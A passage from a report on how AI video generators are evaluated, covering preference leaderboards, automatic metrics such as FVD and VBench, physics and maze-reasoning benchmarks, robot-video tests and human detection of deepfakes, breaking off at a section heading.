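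The claim was more accurate about the following months. The top rating in Arena's March ranking was no higher than in December. Then Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse 1.0 moved well ahead of every model from 2025. Both had 1,211 points in Artificial Analysis' spring ranking, compared with 1,094 for Veo 3.1 and 1,080 for the December version of Sora 2. By the end of 2026, Arena's ratings implied that viewers would choose the best new model over Sora 2 Pro or Veo 3.1 nearly three times in four.

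The rise is unlikely to come from a shift in the rating scale, since Sora 2 Pro's rating stayed within 3 points from late January to December. On Artificial Analysis, Veo 3.1 was 1 point above Kling 3.0 Pro in spring, and the December leader was 178 points above Kling. Comparing both with Kling puts the new leader about 177 points ahead of Veo 3.1, the same gap as on Arena.

Progress since spring 2026 is less certain. On Arena, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash leads Seedance 2.0 by 61 points, which implies that voters would prefer it 59% of the time. But in Artificial Analysis' autumn image-to-video ranking, the leader was only 19 points ahead of Seedance 2.0, within the margins of error. Someone looking only at that ranking could reasonably have said that quality was levelling off again.

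Moore's other prediction, that no model would be best at everything, has held up so far. Even December's overall leader lost to another model in most uses. The votes do not directly measure whether realism is near its limit. Newer models may be winning because they follow prompts more closely or have better sound, even if their pictures look no more real.

### How MAGI-2 was both first and second

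On 25 November 2026, the day after MAGI-2's launch, news reports disagreed about its rank. At 7:19, DoNews placed it second in the world on Artificial Analysis. At 15:50, 罗 (2026), in *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2*, placed it first. Neither report specified which ranking it was citing. At 16:00, 智东西 reported that MAGI-2 was first in image-to-video, ahead of Seedance 2.5. Faisal later described that result as a tie.

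All four reports could be correct. Artificial Analysis has six video rankings, including those for silent video and editing, and a model can lead one and come second in another. It also recalculates the ratings every hour, so a new model's place can change within hours. When two models are nearly tied, a fraction of a point decides which is listed first.

Two weeks later, Agnes Video 3.0 Preview led by a similarly narrow margin. It had 1,178 points from 6,362 votes, which put it 6 points ahead of Utopai X and Wan 3.0. A 6-point lead means viewers prefer the leader about 51% of the time. Price or clip length would matter more to most buyers.

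### What viewers reward and what they miss

Sound helps a model when clips with sound compete against silent ones. Arena ranks both kinds together and lists some models twice, once with sound and once without. In December 2026, Veo 3 was 22nd with sound and 26th without, and the cheaper Veo 3 Fast was 19th with sound and 27th without. Artificial Analysis avoids this effect by ranking silent clips separately.

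Preferences also depend on style. Most of Artificial Analysis' prompts ask for photorealistic video, so a model's skill at hand-drawn animation has little effect on its rating. The company also lets some models rewrite a prompt before generating the clip. Agnes, for example, expands a short description into detailed instructions for camera movement, scenery and sound. A high rating may therefore partly reflect good rewriting, which might help less when a user already writes detailed prompts.

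Voters see only ten-second clips, so the ratings miss strengths and faults that appear only in longer videos. MAGI-2 can generate 30 seconds, but that doesn't raise its rating, and a face that started to change in the fifteenth second wouldn't lower it. A narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. In the editing rankings, a model that declines some prompts is rated only on those it completed.

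Viewers can vote against a video for a factual mistake only if they notice it. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) found that no video from the leading AI platforms showed the dance its reporters requested. A voter who doesn't know the dance would probably choose the smoother or more attractive performance. The same could happen with an explainer video that shows blood flowing the wrong way through the heart.

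## How well do automatic scores judge a generated video?

Blind votes need people to watch every pair of clips, so developers also use automatic metrics, which are scores computed by software. A lab can score thousands of clips overnight and compare two versions of a model long before releasing either. The scores are useful only if they rise when people would say the videos have improved.

### Fréchet Video Distance

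*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. FVD became one of the most widely used metrics for generated video.

A neural network called I3D first turns each clip into a list of numbers, known as features. I3D's developers had trained it to recognize human actions in YouTube videos, and the features are its scores for 400 actions, such as playing the saxophone. Software then fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the features of each set. With many features, a Gaussian has a mean *m*, which lists the average of each feature, and a covariance matrix *S*, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The last step is to compute the distance between the two Gaussians:

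FVD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second compares the spreads, where "Tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better, and two identical Gaussians have a distance of zero.

With a single feature, *S* is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the real clips have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated clips have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The first term, which measures the difference in averages, is (0 − 1)² = 1. The second, which measures the difference in spread, is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, so the FVD is 2. Because spread counts, a model that keeps making nearly the same excellent clip gets a poor FVD. No score for single clips could detect that fault.

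FVD also depends on how many clips are in each set. Unterthiner and colleagues found that two random samples of the same real videos have an FVD above zero, because small samples give inaccurate means and covariances. So two published FVD scores are comparable only if they were computed from the same number of clips. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) found that a reliable estimate takes an impractically large sample and that I3D features do not follow the Gaussian distribution FVD assumes. The paper's alternative, JEDi, gave a stable estimate with 16% as many clips as FVD needed and agreed better with human ratings.

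### Good frames, bad motion

Unterthiner and colleagues reported that FVD matched human judgement well, but they tested it on the crude video models of 2018. Later researchers found that FVD mostly reflects the visual quality of individual frames.

Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, made two warped versions of a set of real videos. One applied the same warp to every frame of a clip. The other used a slightly milder warp that changed from frame to frame, so the picture wobbled badly. Most people would find the steady version closer to the original, yet the wobbling version had the better FVD (310.52 against 317.10, where lower is better). In a larger test on six video datasets, they added flicker while keeping the quality of single frames almost equal. FVD rose by 14% to 18% on four of the datasets, but by less than 4% on a dataset of faces.

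In another experiment, Ge and colleagues removed motion. They generated 16,384 clips with each of several models, replaced every clip with 16 copies of its first frame, and picked 2,048 of these frozen clips to make FVD as low as possible. The selection cut FVD by 32% to 55%. For DIGAN, a model trained on time-lapse films of the sky, the chosen frozen clips scored better than its ordinary moving clips, with an FVD of 116 compared with 157.

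The problem is mainly I3D's features. A network can recognize "playing saxophone" from one frame that contains a saxophone, so I3D's training did not require it to learn much about movement. Ge and colleagues got much better results with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabeled videos. With those features, picking among frozen clips lowered FVD by only 5% to 13%.

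Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found the same bias when they scored clips from ModelScope, the model behind the spaghetti video. With I3D, 29% of the distance from real footage lay along features that respond to appearance and 15% along features that respond to flicker. With VideoMAE-v2, each share was just under 10%.

FVD has other weaknesses that matter more as clips get longer and sharper. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) called it "essentially blind" to content that repeats unrealistically over time. The software also shrinks each video to a square, typically 224 pixels wide, so most of the gain in resolution since 2022 cannot affect the score.

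### VBench's separate detectors

*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) splits video quality into 16 dimensions, because developers can't tell from a single score what to fix. Each dimension has about 100 prompts and its own detector. Some detectors check the video by itself, and others check whether it matches the prompt.

The table shows seven of the dimensions. The ModelScope scores are from Huang and colleagues, and the Veo 3 scores are leaderboard results reprinted in *Motif-Video 2B*, a technical report from April 2026.

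| Dimension | What the software checks | ModelScope | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal flickering | Pixel changes between frames that should be still | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Subject consistency | Whether the subject's visual features stay alike | 89.9% | 97.4% |
| Dynamic degree | Whether the clip contains large movements | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Aesthetic quality | Predicted beauty rating of each frame | 52.1% | 63.8% |
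| Human action | Whether a classifier recognizes the requested action | 92.4% | 99.4% |
| Multiple objects | Whether a detector finds every requested object | 39.0% | 82.2% |
| Spatial relationship | Whether objects are in the requested positions | 33.7% | 84.3% |

The last two rows show clear progress. On flickering, ModelScope already scored within about a point of Veo 3, so that score was of little use for measuring progress almost from the start.

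Much of the improvement in video models doesn't show up in the overall VBench score, because the score gives visual quality four times the weight of agreement with the prompt, where models have improved most. Veo 3 scores 85.06%, OpenAI's first Sora 84.28% and Kling 1.6 83.40%.

Consistency scores alone can favor models that produce less motion, because a nearly motionless video easily stays consistent. Huang and colleagues therefore added a separate dimension, dynamic degree, to measure the amount of motion. Of the four models they tested, VideoCrafter produced the most motion and came last on all four measures of consistency and smoothness.

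### From looking right to being right

By March 2025 several VBench dimensions were close to saturation. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argued that VBench measured "superficial faithfulness", meaning whether a video looks convincing. The paper introduced a successor to measure "intrinsic faithfulness", meaning whether what happens in the video makes sense. The new benchmark has 18 dimensions in five groups: human fidelity, controllability, creativity, physics and common sense.

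VBench-2.0 checks for fake eating, in which a person bites into food that stays whole. A consistency detector would give that clip a high score because the food never changes. VBench-2.0 instead uses a model that can interpret video to answer questions such as whether the food got smaller after the bite. For complicated plots, one model describes the video and a second compares the description with the prompt. Specialized detectors handle other faults, including three that Zheng and colleagues trained on 150,000 images of people to find deformed hands, faces and bodies.

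The first results were very uneven. Sora scored 98% for keeping clothes the same but 8% for changing an object's color, size or texture on request. None of the four models tested scored above 13% on prompts that described a plot in several stages. Zheng and colleagues partly blamed clip length, since most models then made single shots of under ten seconds. Newer models such as MAGI-2 no longer have that limit, so the plot scores no longer describe the field.

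In early 2026, Stanford HAI ranked Veo 3 first on VBench-2.0, with 66.7%. Kling 1.6, the best of the four models originally tested, scores about 57% if the benchmark's five groups are weighted equally. If Veo 3's total uses the same weighting, the gain was roughly ten points. Both totals combine pass rates with other measures, such as the variety among 20 clips made from one prompt, so neither is the percentage of a model's videos that are realistic.

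The prompts also affect the scores. Three of the first four models received prompts that a separate program had expanded, while Sora relied on its own rewriting. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this explained part of Sora's low physics score, so the benchmark's rankings may reflect the prompt rewriting as well as the video models.

### Multimodal models as judges

A more flexible approach is to show a multimodal model frames from the video, the prompt and scoring instructions, and ask it for a rating. Video-Bench, a benchmark built around such judges, covers nine dimensions, five for agreement with the prompt and four for video quality. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Video-Bench's human data as 8,799 clips from seven models, each rated by four people. The raters often disagree, and the paper treats a clip's ratings as reliable only if all four match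 or if one person differs by no more than a point.

Early automatic scores agreed poorly with human judgments of generated video. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compared several models' ratings with about 1,100 human votes on pairs of generated videos. GPT-4o's quality ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with the votes, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Its ratings of how well the video matched the prompt had a correlation of 0.02. CLIPScore, a much simpler measure of similarity between pictures and text, did slightly better, at 0.26.

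Automatic judges have improved since then. In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had experts score 250 videos from 1 to 5 on three qualities, then tested how well various models reproduced the experts' ranking. They also trained a reward model, a judge whose scores developers can use to train a video model or choose among its outputs. The table gives rank correlations with the experts' scores.

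| Judge | Following the prompt | Coherent world | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| FIRM-Video-8B, the same model after training | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These figures are not directly comparable with 0.22, because predicting a vote between two clips is a different task from ranking 250 clips of widely varying quality. They show that judges are better at checking whether a video follows its prompt than at noticing impossible events. GPT-5's coherence scores were off by an average of 1.66 points on the five-point scale, and FIRM-Video-8B's by 0.86.

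Zhang and colleagues got the smaller model to this level by basing the training scores on specific checks. To score how well a video follows its prompt, software splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance from 1 to 5. Suppose a prompt calls for a red car (importance 5), rain (3) and a slow zoom (2). A video with the car and the zoom but no rain gets (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, which the software converts to the five-point scale. For coherence, another model lists the people, objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt, so the list also includes things the prompt didn't request.

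### Lip movement and sound

Researchers usually score lip sync with SyncNet, a network trained on videos of people talking. It converts mouth movement and speech, each a fifth of a second long, into two lists of numbers that are close together when the sound fits the mouth. Software shifts the soundtrack backwards and forwards and measures the distance between the lists at each offset. One score is the smallest distance, and the other, called confidence, is the median distance minus the smallest. Low confidence means that no offset fits much better than the rest.

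For footsteps, slamming doors and other sounds, a network called Synchformer estimates how early or late the audio is. Researchers average the size of the error over many clips, so errors of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds give a score of 0.2 seconds.

These metrics measure only timing. A character can have perfectly synchronized lips while speaking the wrong line in an unsuitable voice. SyncNet also needs a clearly visible face, which rules out many ordinary film shots.

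General video benchmarks mostly don't measure sound. VBench's detectors use only the picture. Zheng and colleagues avoided lip-sync prompts because the result is hard to judge by eye, and Zhang and colleagues removed audio requirements from their checklists. Native audio has been the biggest new feature since 2025, but adding it need not raise a model's score on any of these tests.

### Right about models, wrong about clips

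Huang and colleagues validated VBench by asking people which of two clips was better on each dimension, then comparing each model's win rate in those judgments with its win rate under VBench's automatic scores. The two agreed closely, but each comparison covered only four models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's order exactly. Across 16 dimensions, chance alone would produce at least one perfect match about half the time.

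An automatic score can also rank two models correctly on average while misjudging many individual pairs of clips. Suppose people prefer model A's clip to model B's 70% of the time, and a detector agrees with them on only 60% of pairs, whichever model's clip they preferred. The detector would then score A's clip higher in 54% of pairs (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Over 500 pairs, roughly the number VBench uses to compare two models on one dimension, A would still come out ahead about 96% of the time. The detector would be adequate for a leaderboard but nearly useless to a studio that wanted to discard bad clips automatically.

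### Training towards the score

A metric becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to improve their models. In an extreme example from Ge and colleagues, selection improved the score even though the clips were frozen. Zhai and colleagues warn that training on reward scores can also reduce movement, and VBench's consistency scores would tend to rise as a result.

Picking the best of several clips can also raise a benchmark score without any change to the video model. Zhang and colleagues generated eight clips for each prompt with three small models and kept the one their judge ranked highest. The total VBench score was 0.27 to 1.01 points higher than with the best rival selection method. Veo 3 and Sora are only 0.78 points apart, so a leaderboard needs to include how many attempts each developer made. Users who are willing to pay for eight attempts still benefit from the better clip.

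### Missing models

Automatic leaderboards often lag behind new model releases. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026), a survey from April, named Veo 3 and Sora as the frontier models on VBench, two months after Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 came out. In August, *VGA-BenchV2* (2026) tested twelve models, including ModelScope, but nothing newer than Sora 2. A forecaster who treated the top score on either benchmark as the state of the art would have missed the jump in viewers' preferences that spring.

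Cost is one reason for the gaps. VBench-2.0 has about 1,260 prompts, so generating one eight-second clip per prompt would have cost about $7,600 at Veo 3's original price, and would cost about $700 at the 720p price of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Some researchers do test recent models. *VGI-Bench* (2026), also from August, included Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and MiniMax H3.

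## Do video models follow physical rules and solve visual problems?

A clip can win viewers' votes and still show something impossible, such as a rock that speeds up as it rolls uphill. Researchers disagree about whether video models are learning how the world works or only how it looks. The argument became public when OpenAI showed its first Sora model on 15 February 2024. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called making video models larger "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The company also wrote on the launch page, *Sora*, that it was teaching AI to "understand and simulate the physical world in motion".

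Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said a few days earlier that generating video well was an unsolved problem. After the release, he argued that generating plausible video does not show that a system understands the world. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry*, he also called generating pixels to model the world for action "as wasteful and doomed to failure" as analysis by synthesis, a largely abandoned approach in which a system interprets a scene by trying to recreate it.

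Sora's one-minute clips contradicted LeCun's claim about output within days. His claim about understanding, however, does not depend on how good the clips look. Given the prompt "a glass falls off a table", a model can succeed by generating any convincing fall. Predicting how a particular glass will fall is harder, because the prediction has to match what actually happens.

LeCun objects that predicting pixels is inefficient. According to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*, he expected generative models of sensory input to fail because predicting so many continuous values involves too much uncertainty. A model of a street, for instance, would have to predict the movement of every leaf as well as the oncoming car. LeCun's alternative, V-JEPA, predicts a compressed description of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels.

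OpenAI admitted at the time that Sora had many faults as a simulator. It did not model shattering glass accurately, and food did not always change when somebody ate it. VBench-2.0 later added a check for the second fault.

### Comparing a prediction with the real event

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from 66 filmed experiments. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. Others involve liquids, light, heat and magnets. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos.

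A model receives either the first three seconds of a film or only the last frame of those seconds, usually with a written description that does not reveal the outcome. In the domino experiment, that frame shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second. The model generates the next five seconds, and software compares them with the film. A model that has learned only that rows of dominoes fall will wrongly knock over the dominoes behind the duck too.

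The software marks every pixel that changes noticeably between frames, then measures how far the areas of movement in the two videos overlap:

overlap = area moving in both videos / area moving in either video

Suppose a real ball and a generated ball each cross 1,000 pixels, but only 500 of those pixels are the same. Together they cross 1,500 different pixels, so the overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. One score uses every place where anything moved, a second requires the movement to happen at the right time, and a third takes account of how much movement there was. A fourth measures differences in the pixels' colors.

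Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the researchers defined a score of 100 as the similarity between two takes of the same experiment. On the location of movement, two real takes had an average overlap of 0.678, while the best model, Google's VideoPoet, had 0.204. VideoPoet scored 29.5 overall when given three seconds of video. The best score from a single frame was 22.8, by Runway's Gen-3, and Sora had the lowest score of any model, at 10.0.

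Yet Sora's videos were the hardest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal model, to tell from real ones. Motamed and colleagues showed it pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and at least 74.8% of the time for every other video model. Across the eight entries, the researchers found no significant correlation between this measure of realism and the physics score.

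That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment could have detected only a strong link. With eight data points, a correlation must be larger than about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The eight points also came from only six systems, two of which were tested in two versions. In addition, Sora often cut to a new camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still. A cut changes most of the picture, so the software registers movement almost everywhere, even if the objects move correctly.

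### Judging rules one at a time

Physics-IQ compares each video with one real outcome, so it can penalize a different outcome that is also physically possible. In *VideoPhy-2*, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether the events in a video could happen. Their prompts cover 197 actions, from juggling to bending an object until it breaks. Three trained raters scored each video from 1 to 5 for physical common sense, without seeing the prompt, and checked whether it followed specific rules, such as that a thrown ball should follow a curved path downwards. In a separate task, raters scored how well the video matched its prompt.

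A video passed if its average rating rounded to at least 4 on both scales. The best model, Alibaba's Wan2.1, passed 32.6% of the time overall and 21.9% of the time on 60 especially hard actions. Sora passed 23.3% of the time, on a sample of only 60 videos. Some failures were physically sound videos of the wrong action, so these figures understate how often the physics was acceptable. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

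Generated videos violated about 40% of the rules based on conservation of mass or momentum, but less than 20% of those based on reflection or buoyancy. This may be because a reflection can be checked within one frame, whereas conservation of mass requires keeping track of objects across frames, such as the number of oranges a juggler has.

VideoPhy-2 gives better evidence than Physics-IQ on how a video's looks relate to its physics, because people rated thousands of individual videos. The physics ratings had a correlation of 0.09 with a computed beauty score and practically zero with the amount of motion. The beauty score doesn't measure realism, though, and disagreement among raters lowers any correlation. Still, the results show that developers can't expect to fix the physics by making videos prettier.

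### Physics scores in 2026

Models have improved on Physics-IQ, though the scores remain low. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) ran six newer models on the original test in the single-frame format. The best, Wan 2.2, scored 35.4, up from 22.8 for the best single-frame result of January 2025.

The researchers also found faults in the test. Of the 198 prompts, 69 were unclear or wrong. One described a ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but not how fast it was moving or whether it would hit the duck. In 59 films, the software had detected movement unrelated to the experiment. They rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and gave every experiment equal weight.

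| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-N | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The revision reversed the order of 4 of the 15 pairs of models. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, partly because it had gained the most from the stray movement. So a lead of a few points on the original test is weak evidence that a model handles physics better.

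The strangest result is Sora 2's fall on the original test, from 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release, to 12.7 in April 2026. A further check gave 13.5. The October score was more than four times the first Sora's and higher than any model's in the table, but testing only in April would have suggested that OpenAI had made almost no progress since the first Sora. The October figure comes from one run, but the four runs in April varied by less than a point, so chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point fall. The rewritten prompts doubled the April score, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement, so some of the fall may reflect a change in how the service handled the camera rather than a loss of physical accuracy.

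The best revised score, 34.8, is about a third of what a second take of the real experiment would score. Nobody has measured how well a person could draw the same five seconds, so the score can't be used to compare models with people. The six models tested did not include Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 or Veo 3.1, so the best current systems may do better.

### Solving a maze by filming it

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a video model could do visual tasks "zero-shot", meaning without training on those tasks. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and treated the eight-second video it generated as its answer.

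The researchers generated 18,384 videos. For each of 62 tasks, they made 12 videos and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 showed robot hands opening a jar in all 12 videos, but popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. For seven other tasks, the researchers measured performance more systematically and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3.

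In the maze task, the starting image shows white paths between black walls, with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The prompt is to slide the red circle along the white path until it stops on the green one, keeping the camera and the maze still. Software then follows the red circle through every frame. An attempt fails if the circle crosses or jumps over a wall, or if the goal moves, even if the red circle ends on the goal.

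Each model had ten attempts at each maze. On 5×5 grids, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once, and Veo 2 solved 14%. If every maze were equally hard, those figures would correspond to success rates per attempt of about 14% for Veo 3 (since 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78) and 1.5% for Veo 2. The improvement is large, but at those rates a user with one attempt would usually get a wrong answer from either model.

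One objection is that a language model might be solving the puzzles instead of the video model. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that model probably solved the Sudoku task. For mazes, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the path from the image alone. Given the maze as text, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on nine-by-nine grids. Google's image model Nano Banana drew the path through rectangular mazes at least as well as Veo 3 but failed on every irregular one, so video seems to help most when the path doesn't fit a grid.

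Allowing ten attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. In another task, Veo had to line up all the animals in a photograph, and software counted them. Veo 3 got the number right at least once in ten attempts for up to 93% of the photographs. But randomly guessing a number from one to nine would be right at least once in ten guesses 69% of the time, and Veo 2 did about that well.

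Veo 3's success rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 4% to 68% when it had to complete random patterns symmetrically. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore regard their scores as a lower limit on what the model can do. That interpretation fits failures that a better prompt might fix, but not every failure. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object, Veo 3 did worse than guessing, and taking the most common answer from several attempts made its results worse still, because its approach was consistently wrong.

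Veo 3 also failed at some simple physics. In one video, a falling glass landed without breaking and then stood upright on its own. OpenAI had named shattering glass as a weakness of Sora 19 months earlier.

### A larger test, with human scores

The maze study had no human scores for comparison, but *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) includes them for 100 tasks, with five examples of each. Software checks every answer against a known solution. In one task, a dot must move through a maze, pick up a key and reach the door of the same color. Moving through the maze earns 30% of the score, collecting the key 35%, reaching the door 25% and doing these in the right order 10%. A model that collects the key and then gets lost can score 0.65 without solving the puzzle, so an average of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model solves half the tasks.

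The suite also includes about a million training videos. The researchers trained Wan2.2 further on up to half of them and called the result VBVR-Wan2.2. Half of the 100 test tasks are types that appear in this training data.

| | Overall | Kinds in the training data | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.685 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| Sora 2 | 0.546 | 0.569 | 0.523 |
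| Veo 3.1 | 0.480 | 0.531 | 0.429 |
| Runway Gen-4 Turbo | 0.403 | 0.392 | 0.414 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| Kling 2.6 | 0.369 | 0.408 | 0.330 |

The extra training raised Wan2.2's score by 0.348 on familiar kinds of task and by 0.281 on new ones, so about four-fifths of the gain carried over. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than the training puzzles. The remaining gap between the familiar and new scores partly reflects difficulty, because Wan2.2 already did worse on the new kinds before the training. More data soon stopped helping, as the overall score was 0.689 after 200,000 examples and 0.685 after 500,000, still far below people's.

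Many failures had more to do with control than with reasoning. When asked to delete a marked symbol and leave the others alone, Sora 2 deleted it but then rearranged the others. A viewer might conclude that it understood the instruction but could not keep the rest of the scene still. The trained model was better at leaving things unchanged, though its dot sometimes flickered or split in two on long routes. In another task, it showed a convincing process of trial and error that did not match the required procedure, even when it reached the right answer. A video of reasoning steps therefore does not prove that the model used them.

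To check the automatic scores, the researchers had people choose between videos from nine models. Ranking the models by how often people chose their videos gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their win rates under the software, with a rank correlation above 0.9. As with VBench, this supports the software's ranking of the models but not its scores for individual videos.

### Robots that only exist on video

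LeCun objected to generating pixels as a way of modeling the world for action, so robots are a more relevant test than mazes. Developers already use generated video to produce training examples for robots, because having people operate real machines is slow and expensive. An error in such a video could teach a robot something false.

*Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (Deng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RBench to look for these errors. Each of its 650 test cases pairs a starting image with an instruction. Of these, 250 cover five kinds of task, such as long sequences of actions or cooperation between robots, and 400 cover four kinds of robot, including humanoids and four-legged machines.

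RBench uses multimodal models to check frames from each video for faults, such as a gripper that passes through a cup or a cup that follows the gripper without touching it. The models also check that the robot performs every step in the right order. Like VBench, RBench scores the amount of movement, but it corrects for camera movement and counts only movement by the robot.

Deng and colleagues tested 25 models and found serious shortcomings in physically realistic behavior. Their software's scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with human evaluations. But both the software and the people were judging videos, so neither could tell whether a real robot would succeed after learning from them. For example, a grip that looks firm in a video may be too weak to lift a cup.

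### What would settle the argument

The best evidence for OpenAI's position is the improvement between generations of the same model. Sora 2 scored over four times as much as Sora on Physics-IQ at its release, and Veo 3 solved far more mazes than Veo 2. As far as is known, neither company built in physical laws or maze rules. The reasoning, as Motamed and colleagues set it out, is that a model that must predict how videos continue will do better if it learns that objects fall and liquids mix. They expected progress to continue, despite the low scores they reported.

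The best support for LeCun's position comes from errors that seem to reproduce common patterns in the training videos. When Motamed and colleagues gave Google's Lumiere a clip of a red pool table, it turned the table green, the usual color. When a burning match touched water, Runway's Gen-3 produced a candle for the match to light. The events were impossible even though each frame looked fine. A model trained only on video also can't push an object to see what happens, so it may struggle to distinguish causation from correlation.

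Neither side gave a date or a score, but some results would count heavily against each. If viewers kept voting for new models while those models' predictions of unfamiliar experiments stopped improving, OpenAI's claim that larger models lead towards simulators would look wrong. The plateau after 200,000 training examples is slight evidence against that claim, but it concerns one model and a fixed set of puzzles.

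LeCun's claim about understanding would be hard to defend if a pixel-generating model predicted new experiments almost as well as a second take of the same experiment does, including altered ones like the dominoes with the duck. Some people would still refuse to call that understanding, but they would need a reason other than the model's mistakes. Testing his claim about action would require a different experiment, comparing robots that plan with generated video to robots that use a system like V-JEPA, on the same tasks and with the same amount of computing. If the robots using generated video did as well, LeCun would be wrong that generating pixels is wasteful and doomed to fail.

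## Can people tell generated video and voices from real ones?

A generated video that breaks the laws of physics can still pass for a recording if nobody notices the mistake. Researchers measure how often generated clips pass with real-or-generated tests, in which people watch or listen to a mix of recorded and AI-made clips and judge whether each one is real.

In a well-designed test, the recorded and generated clips differ only in their origin. If the recordings were all sharp and the generated clips all blurry, people could score well just by judging sharpness. Researchers therefore match clips by subject and give them the same length, resolution and volume. They must also remove watermarks. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that removing Sora 2's watermark cut one multimodal model's score at spotting generated clips from 95% to 53%.

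Participants usually have to label each clip "real" or "generated", with no "not sure" option. If half the clips are generated, guessing is right 50% of the time on average. Many researchers keep the proportion secret so that participants can't adjust their answers to it. The proportion may have little effect on accuracy. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and Singh (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, varied the share of fakes in experiments with 2,215 people and found no significant effect on how well they told fakes from real speeches.

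### Why accuracy can mislead

Someone who calls every clip real scores 50% on a balanced test without catching a single fake. If nine clips in ten are real, the same habit scores 90%. Researchers therefore also calculate a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of generated clips that a person calls generated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real clips that the person calls generated. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. If the two rates are equal, the person is as likely to call a real clip generated as a generated one, and d′ is 0.

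Two viewers can have the same accuracy but differ in d′ and in the share of fakes they miss. Suppose one viewer has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. The z values are 0.25 and −0.25, so d′ is about 0.5, and the viewer's accuracy is 60%. A second viewer, who answers "real" more readily, might have rates of 0.3 and 0.1. That viewer's accuracy is also 60%, but d′ is about 0.76, and the viewer misses 70% of the fakes instead of 40%.

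### The baseline from 2024

Deepfakes are AI-made media that look or sound real and are often meant to deceive. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
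| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so these averages don't establish whether people did better than guessing. The interval for audio, for example, is wide enough to include both poor and good performance. Diel and colleagues finished their search in October 2024, seven months before Veo 3 came out, so the results in the table are for older systems.

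### Sounding human and sounding like someone

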